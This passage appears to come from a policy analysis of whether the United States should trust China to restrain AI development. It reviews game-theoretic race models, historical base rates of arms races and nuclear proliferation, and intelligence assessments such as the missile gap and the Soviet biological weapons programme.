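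The expected loss from catastrophe also cancels out in the one-move game, but only when the rival races. Racing then yields −1.8 and holding back yields −2.6, and both figures include an expected catastrophe loss of 1.8. When the rival holds back, only racing carries that expected loss, which favours restraint. Tan's result is therefore close to what the one-move game implies at q = 0. He explains his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in similar terms. They describe countries that can still choose whether to begin racing, while he describes a race already under way in which the rival accelerates by default. An official who accepts his conclusion as a reason to race has already assumed that China will accelerate by default, so she cannot cite the conclusion as evidence that it will.

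His result also depends on the follower getting almost nothing. If the follower were sure of a share of the benefits, being first would matter less, and with equal shares it would not matter. Tan proposes sharing the benefits for this reason, and also proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

A further result concerns the rival's safety conduct directly. If a state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to get there first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

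|D| × (rival's danger − own danger)

With a catastrophe of −9, a Chinese danger of 40% and an American danger of 20%, the premium is 1.8, more than the value of winning itself. A worse catastrophe makes a state that believes it is the safer one more eager to race. Both states can believe this at once, but at least one of them must be wrong.

The same belief raises the trust threshold in the one-move game. If the official thinks a Chinese system would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and an American one 20%, she needs 62% trust instead of 44%. If she thinks the Chinese would be more careful than the Americans and puts their risk at 10%, she needs only 29%. Her decision therefore depends on both the chance that China holds back and the care it would take if it did not. Evidence that Chinese developers test seriously can justify American restraint even if it gives little indication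 of whether they would ever pause.

### When a state that pauses can still win

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They chose 15% after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. They measure the harm of a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of a safe victory, so a C of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe victory is good.

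The model has four possible situations, called worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing reassurance. In Trust, the states face a Stag Hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Subversion, the state that is ahead pauses while the one behind races to overtake it.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, the paper's formulas put the Trust world between a C of about 1.6 and about 8.9, using the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it illustrates. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. If one state is so far ahead that it would win nine times out of ten when both follow the same policy, it pauses whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.0, but the state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. An American official who is confident of a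 large lead should therefore worry less about being overtaken during a pause, but expect Beijing to be harder to persuade.

These results are more hopeful than those of the one-move game, mostly because of one assumption. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but their formulas assume that a state that pauses can still win. Against an equal rival that races, it wins safely about 18% of the time. In the one-move game, a state that holds back alone always loses. After adjusting for scale, a catastrophe of −9 in that game corresponds to a C of 4 here. With those values and a danger of 15%, restraint requires 63% trust in the one-move game and about 31% in Roussel and colleagues' model. If a lone racer were certain to win in their model too, the threshold there would also be 63%.

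So the official can halve the trust she needs by making sure that pausing does not mean losing the race. This is the argument for the insured restraint she considered earlier.

Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. In their formulas, however, somebody always wins, and the uncertainty only determines how much a head start or extra speed helps. When they double this uncertainty, equal rivals pause without reassurance at a C of about 2.2 instead of 8.9, because a state then gains little by racing. This result describes contests with noisy outcomes and may not hold for a technology that might not work at all.

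They also argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move the world towards a stable moratorium. But most of their evidence is Western, and a moratorium requires both governments to be afraid enough. They treat C as a fact that both states face, and leave to later work what happens when the states' beliefs about C differ or they don't know who is ahead.

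### A rival that may never stop

In all these models, each state makes one choice and cannot respond to the other, whereas real governments can watch each other and react. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models a race between two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop permanently. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could at any moment end both firms' profits for good. Once both stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

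The first case has two firms that are known to be rational and can see each other perfectly. At some point, each would rather stop than advance alone after its rival has stopped. If one firm stops there, its rival sees this at once and stops too. Knowing this, neither goes any further. They don't need a treaty or have to guess what the other will do, because each firm can get the other to stop by stopping first.

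In the next version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped earns less and less while its rival advances, and remains exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing course on its own. This can happen even when both firms would rather stop.

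In the main numerical example, a disaster takes one unit of time to arrive, on average, while either firm is racing. Per unit of current profit, a firm's future is worth 10 if both firms stop now, about 1.18 if both race forever, and about 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. With these values, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average monitoring delay exceeds 15 units. Two firms that are each sure the other will act sensibly could therefore stop racing even with very poor monitoring.

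This changes when each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh add a "crazy" type of firm, which never stops, whatever it sees. For a government, this type could also be a leadership that thinks the danger is imaginary. The paper measures trust as odds, the probability that the rival is rational divided by the probability that it is crazy.

Trust here means the probability that China is the kind of player that would stop under the right conditions. It differs from q in the one-move game, which was the probability that China holds back. Even if the official were 90% sure that China is that kind of player, China might still race because it might doubt the United States.

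A rational firm has two ways to bring about a joint stop, and each requires a different amount of trust. It can stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows. If the rival never stops, this costs 1.18 − 0.74, or about 0.44. If the rival is rational, the gain depends on how soon it notices. With an average delay of two units, stopping first against a rational rival is worth about 3.24, which is 2.07 more than racing forever before rounding. The firm should stop first if the odds are at least:

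0.44 / 2.07 = 0.21

Odds of 0.21 are a probability of about 17%.

Both firms can instead stop on a date that each expects. Each is then tempted to continue past the date until it has proof that the rival has stopped. With the same delay, a firm that waits for proof gets about 5.45 from a rational rival instead of 10, so it loses 4.55 by waiting. If the rival never stops, waiting leaves the firm 0.44 better off, as before. The firm should stop on the date if the odds that its rival is rational are at least 0.44 / 4.55, or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.

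These two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

- **Low trust (below about 9%).** Every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- **Medium trust (between about 9% and 17%).** Rational firms may stop immediately or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.
- **High trust (above about 17%).** Stopping immediately is still an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is limited. It is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds.

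The guarantee in the high zone is weak just above the threshold, where the limit is close to 100%. The limit doesn't fall to 25% until the odds are twice the threshold.

The low percentages should not reassure Washington or Beijing, because they come from an example in which racing is extremely dangerous and a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. If the disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 1, with the other values unchanged, stopping first requires about 38% trust. The example also violates a condition that Fudenberg and Koh set for this part of the model on how heavily firms discount the future, although all its payoffs remain finite. The pattern of the three zones is more useful than the exact percentages.

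### Why faster detection can do harm

In this model, faster detection of whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof, which weakens the incentive to stop on an expected date. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their example at several detection speeds. The last column is for a pair of firms whose trust stays at odds of 0.09, or a probability of about 8.3%.

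| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% | Stopping at once or racing forever |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% | Racing forever |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | Racing forever |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

With a delay of four units, a firm that waits for proof keeps the race going for a long time and will probably be ruined before the proof arrives, so it does better to stop on the expected date. If better monitoring cuts the delay to between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait. Neither stops, so the proof never comes and disaster is certain. A firm with this much trust is willing to stop first only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units.

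Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to halt their largest training runs on the same day. If each needed a year to confirm the other's halt, waiting for proof before stopping would mean a year of extra danger. If confirmation took only a month, an official in Washington might well recommend waiting, and her counterpart in Beijing might do the same. The model suggests that two states that only partly improve their monitoring should also agree on who stops first. This is an inference from one stylised race, but it is a good reason to doubt that more transparency always helps.

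In the example, if trust is below about 5%, stopping first isn't worthwhile however quickly the rival detects it, because a rival that never stops won't respond even to instant news of a stop. Governments in that position need evidence of which type of rival they face, such as costly signals.

It also matters whether stopping is permanent. Anthropic's six-week postponement is far from permanent, and most pauses that governments discuss could be reversed. When stopping is reversible, Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to resume could either sustain a longer race or support an earlier stop. They also consider danger that remains after everyone stops, such as from a risky system that stays in use. In that case, firms that already face severe danger have less to protect, so a higher level of risk can prolong the race.

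### Hidden models

In September the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the top speed of AI development. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. Firms can race at top speed or advance together only as fast as safety research does.

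The outcome again depends on how dangerous racing is, which the paper summarises as a constant rate of disaster that would make racing equally unattractive. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level with safety research cannot keep pacing forever. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not. Between these values, both pacing and always racing are equilibria.

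In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 90% of top speed, the limits would be 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing possible at a lower level of danger, mainly because a firm gives up less by moving only as fast as safety research does.

So far, each firm can see how advanced the other's systems are. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new system stays inside the firm for a fixed time L before release. Until release, it earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can see anything. The rival can punish the firm by racing too, but it can't take the lead away.

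Pacing is still impossible if the danger is low, and it can be sustained at any lag if the danger is high. In between, as long as the disaster rate always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing can be sustained only up to a maximum lag. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate, that maximum is about 0.09 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. These units don't correspond to calendar time. The less dangerous firms think racing is, the less secrecy pacing can withstand. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

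Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly keep their best models in-house for months. An official in Beijing who sees only released models therefore learns of an American sprint too late to prevent the resulting lead, and she may decide to sprint first. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this lag by reporting on internal progress.

More transparency always helps pacing in the September model but can do harm in the July model. The September firms have no doubt that their rival is rational, and they cooperate by threatening to race if they catch each other cheating, so earlier detection strengthens the threat. In the July model, transparency did harm when firms that doubted their rival put off stopping until they had proof. The July warning is more relevant to two governments that doubt each other.

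### From firms to states

Both papers are about firms and extend to states only tentatively. The July paper says in a footnote that its model "may also apply" to nation states, and the September paper is similarly cautious about competition between the United States and China.

The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so the worst that can happen to them is losing those profits. A government also has to consider the people a disaster would harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took such harm into account, so governments that care about their populations might sustain it more easily than the firms in the model. But a government may fear subordination to its rival much more than a firm fears losing customers, which would make racing more attractive.

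A firm can also stop without its country stopping. When Anthropic delayed its training run, its American competitors were free to continue theirs, so an observer in Beijing could not treat the delay as an American stop. Roussel and colleagues argue that a party facing an election every four years may choose policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest. The type that matters to Beijing may therefore change with the next president, but all these models keep it fixed for the whole race.

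## Base rates: how often rival states have raced

An official who knows her trust threshold still needs an estimate to compare with it. She can draw one from past rivalries, but the base rate of racing ranges from 4% to 55%, depending on which states she counts as comparable.

### What counts as a race

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes arming as ubiquitous and agreed limits on it as exceedingly rare. If racing just meant arming without an agreed limit, the historical base rate among pairs of rivals would be close to 100%, so researchers define racing more narrowly.

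In an early definition, the political scientist Samuel Huntington described an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions, driven by conflicting aims and mutual fear. Budget figures don't show aims or fears. As Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou explain, many researchers now count *mutual military build-ups* instead, periods when both sides expand their forces for whatever reason. A build-up is an arms race only if each side is arming because of the other.

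*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) provides the most widely used count of arms races. The political scientist Steven Miller restates its test in the notes to his own dataset, *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*. Two rivals must each increase military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for at least three years, and historical evidence must support the view that they were responding to each other.

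Even with a test this exact, researchers disagree about cases. Miller drops an arms race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944 because the two were already at war, and one between Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s because he finds only one year of Somali mobilisation. Greece and Turkey are harder to classify. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, one group of scholars found build-ups in 1934–36 and 1975–78 and thought only the later one might be an arms race. Other scholars found no build-up between Greece and either Turkey or the Ottoman Empire, although Greece and the Ottomans fought four wars and, from 1912 to 1914, competed to buy battleships.

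If the official in Washington applied the 8% test to AI spending, both countries would probably pass easily. She would then have to decide whether Chinese developers were expanding because of the Americans or because customers wanted their products, and the spending figures would not help her with that.

### How often rivals build up

Gibler and colleagues studied *strategic rivals*, pairs of states whose leaders see each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993. Their appendix, which peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry* reproduces as a data file, lists 71 arms races. William Thompson, the political scientist who identified these rivalries, counted 174 of them between 1816 and 1999. If no pair raced twice, about 41% of rivalries included an arms race, and the share is lower if any pair did.

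But rivalries can last for generations, and the official is asking about next year. Suppose the average rivalry lasted 30 years and the average race four. Rivals would then have spent 284 of 5,220 rivalry-years racing, or about 5%. Both 41% and 5% can be fair summaries of the same history, the first measured by rivalry and the second by year.

Miller's dataset gives a figure similar to the second one, though it is calculated differently. The dataset covers 2,324 confrontations (runs of threats or uses of force) between strategic rivals. Only 95 of them, or 4%, began when a mutual build-up was already under way.

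The figures are higher for major powers, a rough stand-in for closely matched rivals. Three older studies counted how many disputes among major powers followed an arms race, and how many of those became wars. Michael Wallace published his count in 1979, and Paul Diehl re-examined it in 1983. In 1997, Susan Sample compared several measures and sets of disputes to try to settle the argument. The row for Sample uses Diehl's measure of an arms race.

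| Count | Disputes or confrontations | Share that came after an arms race or build-up | War after a race or build-up | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 28% | 82% | 4% |
| Diehl | 86 | 15% | 23% | 12% |
| Sample | 257 | 21% | 26% | 8% |
| Miller (all strategic rivals) | 2,324 | 4% | 21% | 8% |

Wallace's 82% depended heavily on the two world wars, which he split into many pairs of states, counting each pair separately. Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race, which may also have included one-sided build-ups. Sample's result is more believable. Of her 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 became wars, compared with about 6 that would have if arms races had nothing to do with war.

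These studies are also a problematic source of base rates because they start from disputes. Gibler and colleagues point out that such a sample would miss any race that deterred the other side from starting a dispute. To avoid this, they identified arms races separately from disputes, and they found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. If they are right, a sample of disputes contains too many races, and major powers spent less of their time racing than the table's 15–28% suggests.

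On the other hand, all four counts try to leave out one-sided build-ups. Such build-ups include the outcome that an official considering restraint most wants to avoid, in which China races while the United States holds back.

Rivals also differ in how likely they are to race. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, a later article by Rider, treats a race partly as a costly way for states to learn about each other. Rider found that races are most likely when the stakes are high and the two sides are very uncertain about each other, for instance after a new leader takes office. Both conditions seem to hold for the United States and China on AI, so the official has some reason to start with an estimate above the average for rivals.

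### Why agreed restraint is so rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections can endanger the state being inspected. Arming is expensive, and two states could often reach the same political settlement without paying for it. Letting in each other's inspectors would make cheating visible, but inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating and enough secrecy to keep the inspected state safe, and often no level of inspection provides both. If this explanation is right, the scarcity of arms control doesn't show that rivals usually want to race.

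In their model, one state might arm secretly while the other watches. The first state will keep to a deal without inspections if:

(chance that arming succeeds or the other side detects it) × (reward for complying) ≥ (chance that arming succeeds) × (gain from being armed) − (cost of trying)

Suppose a secret effort to build new weapons costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success in each period, the weapons would be worth 40, and the deal offers a reward of 5. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the discounting of future payoffs.) The expected gain from cheating is 10% of 40, minus the cost of 1, which is 3. If spies would detect a failed effort 20% of the time, the chance that the effort either succeeds or is discovered is 28%. The expected loss from forfeiting the reward is then 28% of 5, or 1.4, so the state cheats. Detection would have to reach about 56% for the deal to hold.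 Inspections might achieve that, but if they also exposed the state's defences, the state could be safer with no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings: the effort to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The most successful interwar limits covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage without sending inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

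So a record of few agreements is weak evidence that rivals prefer racing. Two states in a Stag Hunt might fail to agree because neither can safely accept inspections. The official should also be careful about treating a refusal to be inspected as a sign of guilt. On Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had no weapons programme to hide. China could likewise refuse to open its data centres for security reasons, even if it had nothing to hide.

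Their three settings also account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries. A count of cases gives the Cold War no more weight than a three-year build-up between two small neighbours. Weighting each case by money spent would give a much darker picture of how rivals behave.

### Nuclear weapons, and technologies that nobody rushed to build

States already know what more tanks and soldiers will do. The decision to build a nuclear weapon was closer to the one governments face with AI, because it involved a new technology that might change the balance of power.

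Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, sort states by how far they went towards nuclear weapons. A state *explored* them if its leaders authorised work on the option or linked nuclear research to the military. It *pursued* them if it went further, for example with a cabinet-level decision to build weapons or equipment that has no other use. It *acquired* them once it had a working weapon. Philipp Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts about 31 states that explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched weapons programmes and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons.

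Of the 31 states that explored building nuclear weapons, 17 (55%) went on to pursue them and 32% succeeded. These 31 are convenient to use because historians have documented them, but they leave out states that could have built a bomb and never looked into it. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that at least 40 countries had the know-how. Dividing the 17 by 40 gives about 43%, which is only a rough figure because some of the 17 began with little know-how of their own.

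Researchers and governments have shown more restraint with other technologies. *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, lists examples. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on some genetic engineering in the 1970s. For about three decades, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against a common streptococcus. Scientists have not tried to clone humans at any scale, and governments have not tried to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

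The examples show that people don't always build whatever looks useful. But they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody has a full list of the tempting technologies that people could have built. Most also involved little rivalry between states. No government feared, for example, that an enemy would dominate the world by cloning humans first. Grace allows that some of the weapons states gave up may not have been very useful. The list is better evidence that regulators and scientists can hold back a technology than that rival governments will do so.

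*Why Policy Makers Should Beware Claims of New "Arms Races"* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, 2022) argues that Americans have made a different error before by overestimating a rival's progress, as with the feared German atomic bomb and the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. This gives the official a reason to discount her colleagues' feeling that a race is on, but it does not lower the rates above, which come from budgets and weapons programmes that existed. Belfield and Ruhl also didn't set out to count the alarms that proved correct, so she can't use their examples to estimate how often such claims are wrong.

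### How far the rate moves

For major powers, the official uses Sample's figure, which lies between those for the other two reference classes. The last column overstates restraint because it includes every case without a build-up or weapons programme.

| Reference class | What counts as racing | Cases | Rate of racing | Implied chance of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strategic rivals | Mutual build-up before a confrontation | 95 of 2,324 | 4% | 96% |
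| Major powers | Arms race before a dispute | 53 of 257 | 21% | 79% |
| States that explored nuclear weapons | Launching a weapons programme | 17 of 31 | 55% | 45% |

With the payoffs she used earlier, full restraint was best if the chance of Chinese restraint was above 80%, and insured restraint, which keeps the means to resume quickly, was best between 17% and 80%. The rate for all rivals therefore supports full restraint, and the rate for nuclear rivals supports insured restraint. The rate for major powers is just below 80% with Sample's figure of 21%, but would be above it with Diehl's 15%, so her advice based on that class would depend on which of two academic coding rules she used.

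Chance can also skew a rate estimated from a small class. If we assume, as Laplace's rule does, that all rates were equally likely before seeing the data, then 17 cases out of 31 imply a 95% probability that the true rate of pursuit lies between about 38% and 71%.

Even this range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 31 decisions were independent. The United States pressed several of its allies to give up nuclear weapons work, and some states began their programmes because a neighbour had one. If the 31 decisions hold only as much information as 10 independent ones, the range widens to between about 27% and 80%, and the implied chance of restraint is between about 20% and 73%. That whole range lies within the limits for insured restraint, so the advice stays the same for an official who accepts the nuclear class and those payoffs.

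She should also accept that the official in Beijing can apply the same table to the United States. If 55% is a fair starting estimate of the chance that China will race, it is also a fair starting estimate of the chance that the United States will.

### Build-ups are not neglect of safety

All these rates are based on counts of weapons, soldiers or weapons programmes, and none measures whether the rival cut corners on safety, which is what the official most wants to know.

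To get from one to the other, she needs two more numbers: how often states neglect safety when they are building up, and how often they do so when they are not. Then:

chance of neglect = (rate of build-up × neglect during a build-up) + (rate of no build-up × neglect otherwise)

If she guesses 70% and 30%, the three reference classes give probabilities of 32%, 38% and 52% that China neglects safety. The gap between the lowest and highest has shrunk from 51 percentage points to 20, and all three now favour insured restraint. If she thought neglect equally common in both situations, the choice of class would make no difference.

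No dataset on arms races or nuclear programmes contains those two numbers. A researcher could try to build one from records of accidents, skipped tests and overruled safety officers, but governments tend to keep such records secret, and the most careless programmes may have kept the fewest. For now, both numbers are her own guesses, and they affect her estimate more than any others.

### Whether AI has a reference class at all

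This history may not apply to AI, because governments order tanks and warheads, while companies build most advanced AI and sell it for profit. A company might rush a model out to beat a domestic competitor even if no foreign rival existed, so the rate at which states have raced could be far too low for AI. It could also be too high, because companies have to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, and the builders of secret weapons mostly do not.

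The nuclear class is also an imperfect match because its 31 states were deciding whether to start a weapons programme, whereas the United States and China are already developing advanced AI. The official needs to know how quickly and how carefully a state proceeds once it has started. The conduct of the nuclear powers after their first bomb would be a closer match, but there were only ten of them, too few for a precise rate.

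Someone who thinks profit matters most could take the base rate from regulated industries instead. Competing drug companies hold back profitable products until trials are complete. But they do so because a regulator can stop them from selling, and a government that feared losing to a foreign rival might weaken the regulator.

No class fits well, as the sceptic says, but the official still has to choose a prior. Laplace's rule with no record gives 50%, which is close to the nuclear figure but rests on less evidence. She could instead average the classes' rates, weighting each class by how well she thinks it fits. Weights of 20% for all rivals, 30% for major powers and 50% for the nuclear class give a 35% chance of racing, and swapping the first and last weights gives 19%. The weights are a judgement, but a colleague can see and dispute them.

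An analyst should revise a historical base rate more readily if the history is a poor fit for AI. Suppose she starts with a 35% chance that Chinese developers will choose speed over safety on a given occasion, and then sees them choose safety twice. If she gives the base rate as much weight as 31 observed choices, her estimate falls only to 33%. If she gives it the weight of only four because she thinks the history fits AI poorly, her estimate falls to 23%.

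## Historical cases in which the assumption was later checked

Base rates describe what states did, but not how accurately outsiders judged it at the time. That accuracy matters to an official because she is an outsider too. Captured files, defectors or photographs have occasionally exposed a hidden programme, allowing historians to compare it with what the other side had assumed. On biological weapons, for example, Koblentz (2009) finds that intelligence agencies have a long record of both underestimating and overestimating their adversaries.

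### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany started a uranium programme the following April. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, and soon controlled uranium mines in Bohemia and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. Physicists who had fled Hitler knew many of the people involved and respected their ability. The American and British governments assumed that Germany was racing to build a bomb and might be ahead.

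Nearly all the evidence about a German bomb concerned talent and materials. Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium and wanted more heavy water, but both facts fitted a research reactor as well as a bomb. In late 1943 the United States set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe in search of laboratories, papers and physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944 they found documents that convinced their chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In Haigerloch the next spring, they dismantled an experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. The British then held ten German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. Some of them at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

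The worst-case assumption about Germany's nuclear programme was wrong. By 1942 the German army had concluded that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and it handed the programme to a research council. A rival that neglects a technology because it expects little from it, as Germany did, rather than out of caution, may start racing as soon as someone else succeeds.

The harm done by overestimating the German bomb project is hard to measure. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but the United States might have built a bomb anyway, and in 1941 nobody could rule out a German one. Fear of a German bomb also led Norwegian saboteurs to sink a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany in February 1944, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. The American project continued after the German threat disappeared, and only one of its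 scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite two months later. That December, American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be on a "crash" basis, according to a historical essay by the CIA (1975). They knew the missile worked and that Soviet leaders wanted many of them, so they assumed rapid deployment. They had very little evidence about how many the Soviets had deployed.

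The agencies disagreed widely about the numbers. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) sets out the forecasts each had made the year before. The later figures come from a declassified estimate of September 1961, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
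|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

As early as April 1960, a small group of intelligence officers came close to the truth. They reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union, although the official estimate projected 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year. The report did not settle the dispute, because spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Suppose the planes had covered a tenth of the likely areas (an invented figure) and that 35 launchers would fill about four complexes of eight. The chance of missing all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so seeing none was weak evidence that none existed.

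By September 1961, satellites had improved coverage so much that the analysts believed they could see more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely. The CIA's old forecast of 150 launchers would have filled about 19 complexes of eight, so the analysts should have found nine or ten. They had found only five confirmed or possible complexes, some of them unfinished. If each complex had an even chance of being in view, the chance of finding five or fewer out of 19 would be about 3%. Finding so few had become strong evidence against the forecast because the analysts now knew how much of the likely area they had searched.

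The Air Force still insisted on an estimate of about 50 Soviet launchers. That many would fill only about six complexes, so a simple count could not rule it out. The true number was probably lower than even the joint estimate, since the Soviet Union had built only a few launch pads for its first ICBM.

According to the September estimate, the force was so small because the first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely. The leadership had therefore apparently decided in about 1958 to build a few and wait for a better model. American analysts had been right that Moscow wanted several hundred missiles. A later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. But the analysts had wrongly assumed that a rival would build what it wanted as soon as it could.

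The analysts did not exaggerate everything. The same September estimate put Soviet medium-range launchers, which threatened Europe, at 250 to 300, essentially the earlier figure. The analysts also concluded that Moscow wanted more of these weapons than they had supposed.

In a short history called *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA describes the old forecasts as "reasonable, although erroneous". Soviet leaders had encouraged the error by boasting about their missiles, and it harmed both sides. The Kennedy administration expanded the American missile force even after the gap had been disproved. Many historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

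### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A British draft had included on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed them, as Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A state that planned to cheat therefore gave up very little by signing. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to the treaty in 1971, and at the end of that year its leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme.

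Western governments mostly assumed that Moscow was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, or at least did not look hard for cheating. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) says that these governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost their specialists. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, which left the impression that they did not work well and that nobody would want them. *Under the Microscope* (Zabrocka, 2013), which draws on declassified American documents, gives more weight to the fact that research on dangerous microbes looks much the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or a weapon.

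In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. At least 68 died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The first public reports came that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. Until then, American analysts had not known to look for signs of an outbreak. When they went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, they found roadblocks, decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19 and evidence of a visit by the defence minister.

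By March 1980 the agencies saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records a partial dissent by the State Department, which accepted that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence of current production.

The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. This explanation was credible because anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence, and he doubted that there had been a leak. An American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The agencies that alleged a leak had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East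 Asia, a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson called the tainted-meat story "completely plausible".

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team there that year and again in 1993. They found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow plume downwind from Compound 19, where maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. The intelligence agencies were right about the leak but wrongly attributed the later deaths to contaminated meat.

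The programme behind the leak was larger than the Reagan administration had alleged. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including plants that could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Davis puts the total staff at about 65,000 or more. They disagree about the programme's reach. Davis writes that long-range missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985, while Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads and thinks the likely targets were in Europe and China.

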